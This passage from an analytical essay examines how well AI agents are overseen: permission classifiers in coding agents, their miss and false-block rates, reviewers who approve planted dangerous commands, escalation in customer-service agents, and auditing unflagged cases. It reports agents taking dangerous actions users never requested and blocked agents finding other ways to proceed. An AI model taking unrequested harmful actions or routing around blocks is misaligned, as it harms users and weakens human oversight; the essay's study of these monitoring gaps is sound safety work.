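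None of these tests measured how common dangerous actions are. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, and a classifier missed 17% of dangerous calls and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, about one in six blocked calls would be dangerous. So many false blocks may be tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

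Ji and colleagues' 81% is so much higher partly because they chose tasks that leave it unclear how much the user has authorised, and partly because they counted every dangerous action, including those the classifier never saw. Of the 253 actions, 93 didn't reach the classifier, and auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting it. The judge considered more than half of all the actions dangerous, so the figure describes a stress test and isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It does show that a system can have a high miss rate even when its classifier has a low one.

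Each of the 1,053 human testers also saw one approval request in which a planted dangerous command had replaced the real one, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a problem for escalation rules in general, because the cost threshold assumes that the reviewer decides correctly. If the person reviewing the $990 refund approves nearly everything, the shop pays for a review that gives little protection.

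The testers were working on practice code, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. But Anthropic also reports that actual users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those are presumably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people review requests more carefully when there is something substantial to judge.

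Anthropic then had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody graded the unflagged sessions, so these figures don't establish how common such harm is in either mode. The gap could arise if the safety systems flag more trivial cases in auto mode, or if people choose manual approval for riskier work.

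Cursor, another company that makes a coding agent, has published less about errors. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that their classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own developers and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate for either set. A low interruption rate is easier on users, but it could mean either that the classifier is accurate or that it lets too much through.

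### Handoffs in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the refund desk. In August 2024, the retailer Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on standardised requests while handling the rest. The data cover 680,676 chats. An algorithm monitored the agent's conversations and called in the worker when a problem exceeded the agent's abilities or a customer became frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own judgment.

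The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back about the same issue, but ratings of the chats it was eligible to handle fell substantially. When the algorithm escalated a technical problem, the worker preserved service quality. When it escalated because the customer was frustrated, the worker was less successful, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the escalation coming after the customer's frustration had built up. A signal that correctly identifies a failing conversation can therefore come too late to help.

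The study measured quality by customers' ratings from 1 to 5, which they gave in only 17% of chats, and by whether they made contact again within seven days. Neither measure is an audit, and both can make a wrong refund decision look better than a correct one. A customer who gets $990 refunded to a credit card against the rules will probably give a high rating and not come back, while one who is correctly refused may do the opposite.

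*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handoffs by an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them. Calculating recall requires knowing which customers needed a person, including those the agent never passed on. This is known in synthetic scenarios, which the paper used to measure how accurately the agent classified cases. To estimate recall in live traffic, a company would have to read a sample of the conversations that the agent did not hand off.

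A survey cited by Wang and colleagues found that 35% of senior executives reported having adopted AI agents by 2023 and another 44% planned to do so soon. Adoption rates don't show whether the agents escalate the right cases.

### The cases nobody reviewed

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests and escalates 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that it would have got 200 of those wrong. The shop then knows that 20% of its escalations were justified, but not what share of all errors the signal caught, because nobody reviewed the other 9,000 requests. If the agent got 1% of those wrong, the signal caught 200 of 290 errors, or 69%. If it got 5% wrong, the signal caught 200 of 650, or 31%.

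Improving the signal with data from escalated cases won't correct this by itself. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer service agent that sends unresolved conversations to staff, shows them the evidence it had retrieved, and collects their annotations. These annotations are a sensible source of corrections for cases the agent couldn't resolve, but if the agent confidently gives a wrong answer and the customer accepts it, the conversation looks resolved and may never reach the staff.

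When a permission classifier blocks an action such as a deletion, nobody sees what the action would have done, so someone has to judge whether the block was right. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but without a review, the blocks could equally be false alarms.

The shop could plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, so that it knows how many there are to catch. For example, it could add fake refund requests that break the policy and count how many its checks stop. The result would apply only to the kinds of error it planted.

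A random audit can also find errors that nobody anticipated. Alves and Vermeersch recommend having people review a fraction of high-confidence answers, to notice when conditions change and to collect data for retraining. Suppose the shop checks 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed refunds and finds three errors. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the signal caught somewhere between 43% and 91% of all errors. At $5 a review, the audit would cost $1,500. None of the field records above includes such an audit of unflagged cases, so we can't tell from them how many errors the signal missed in real use.
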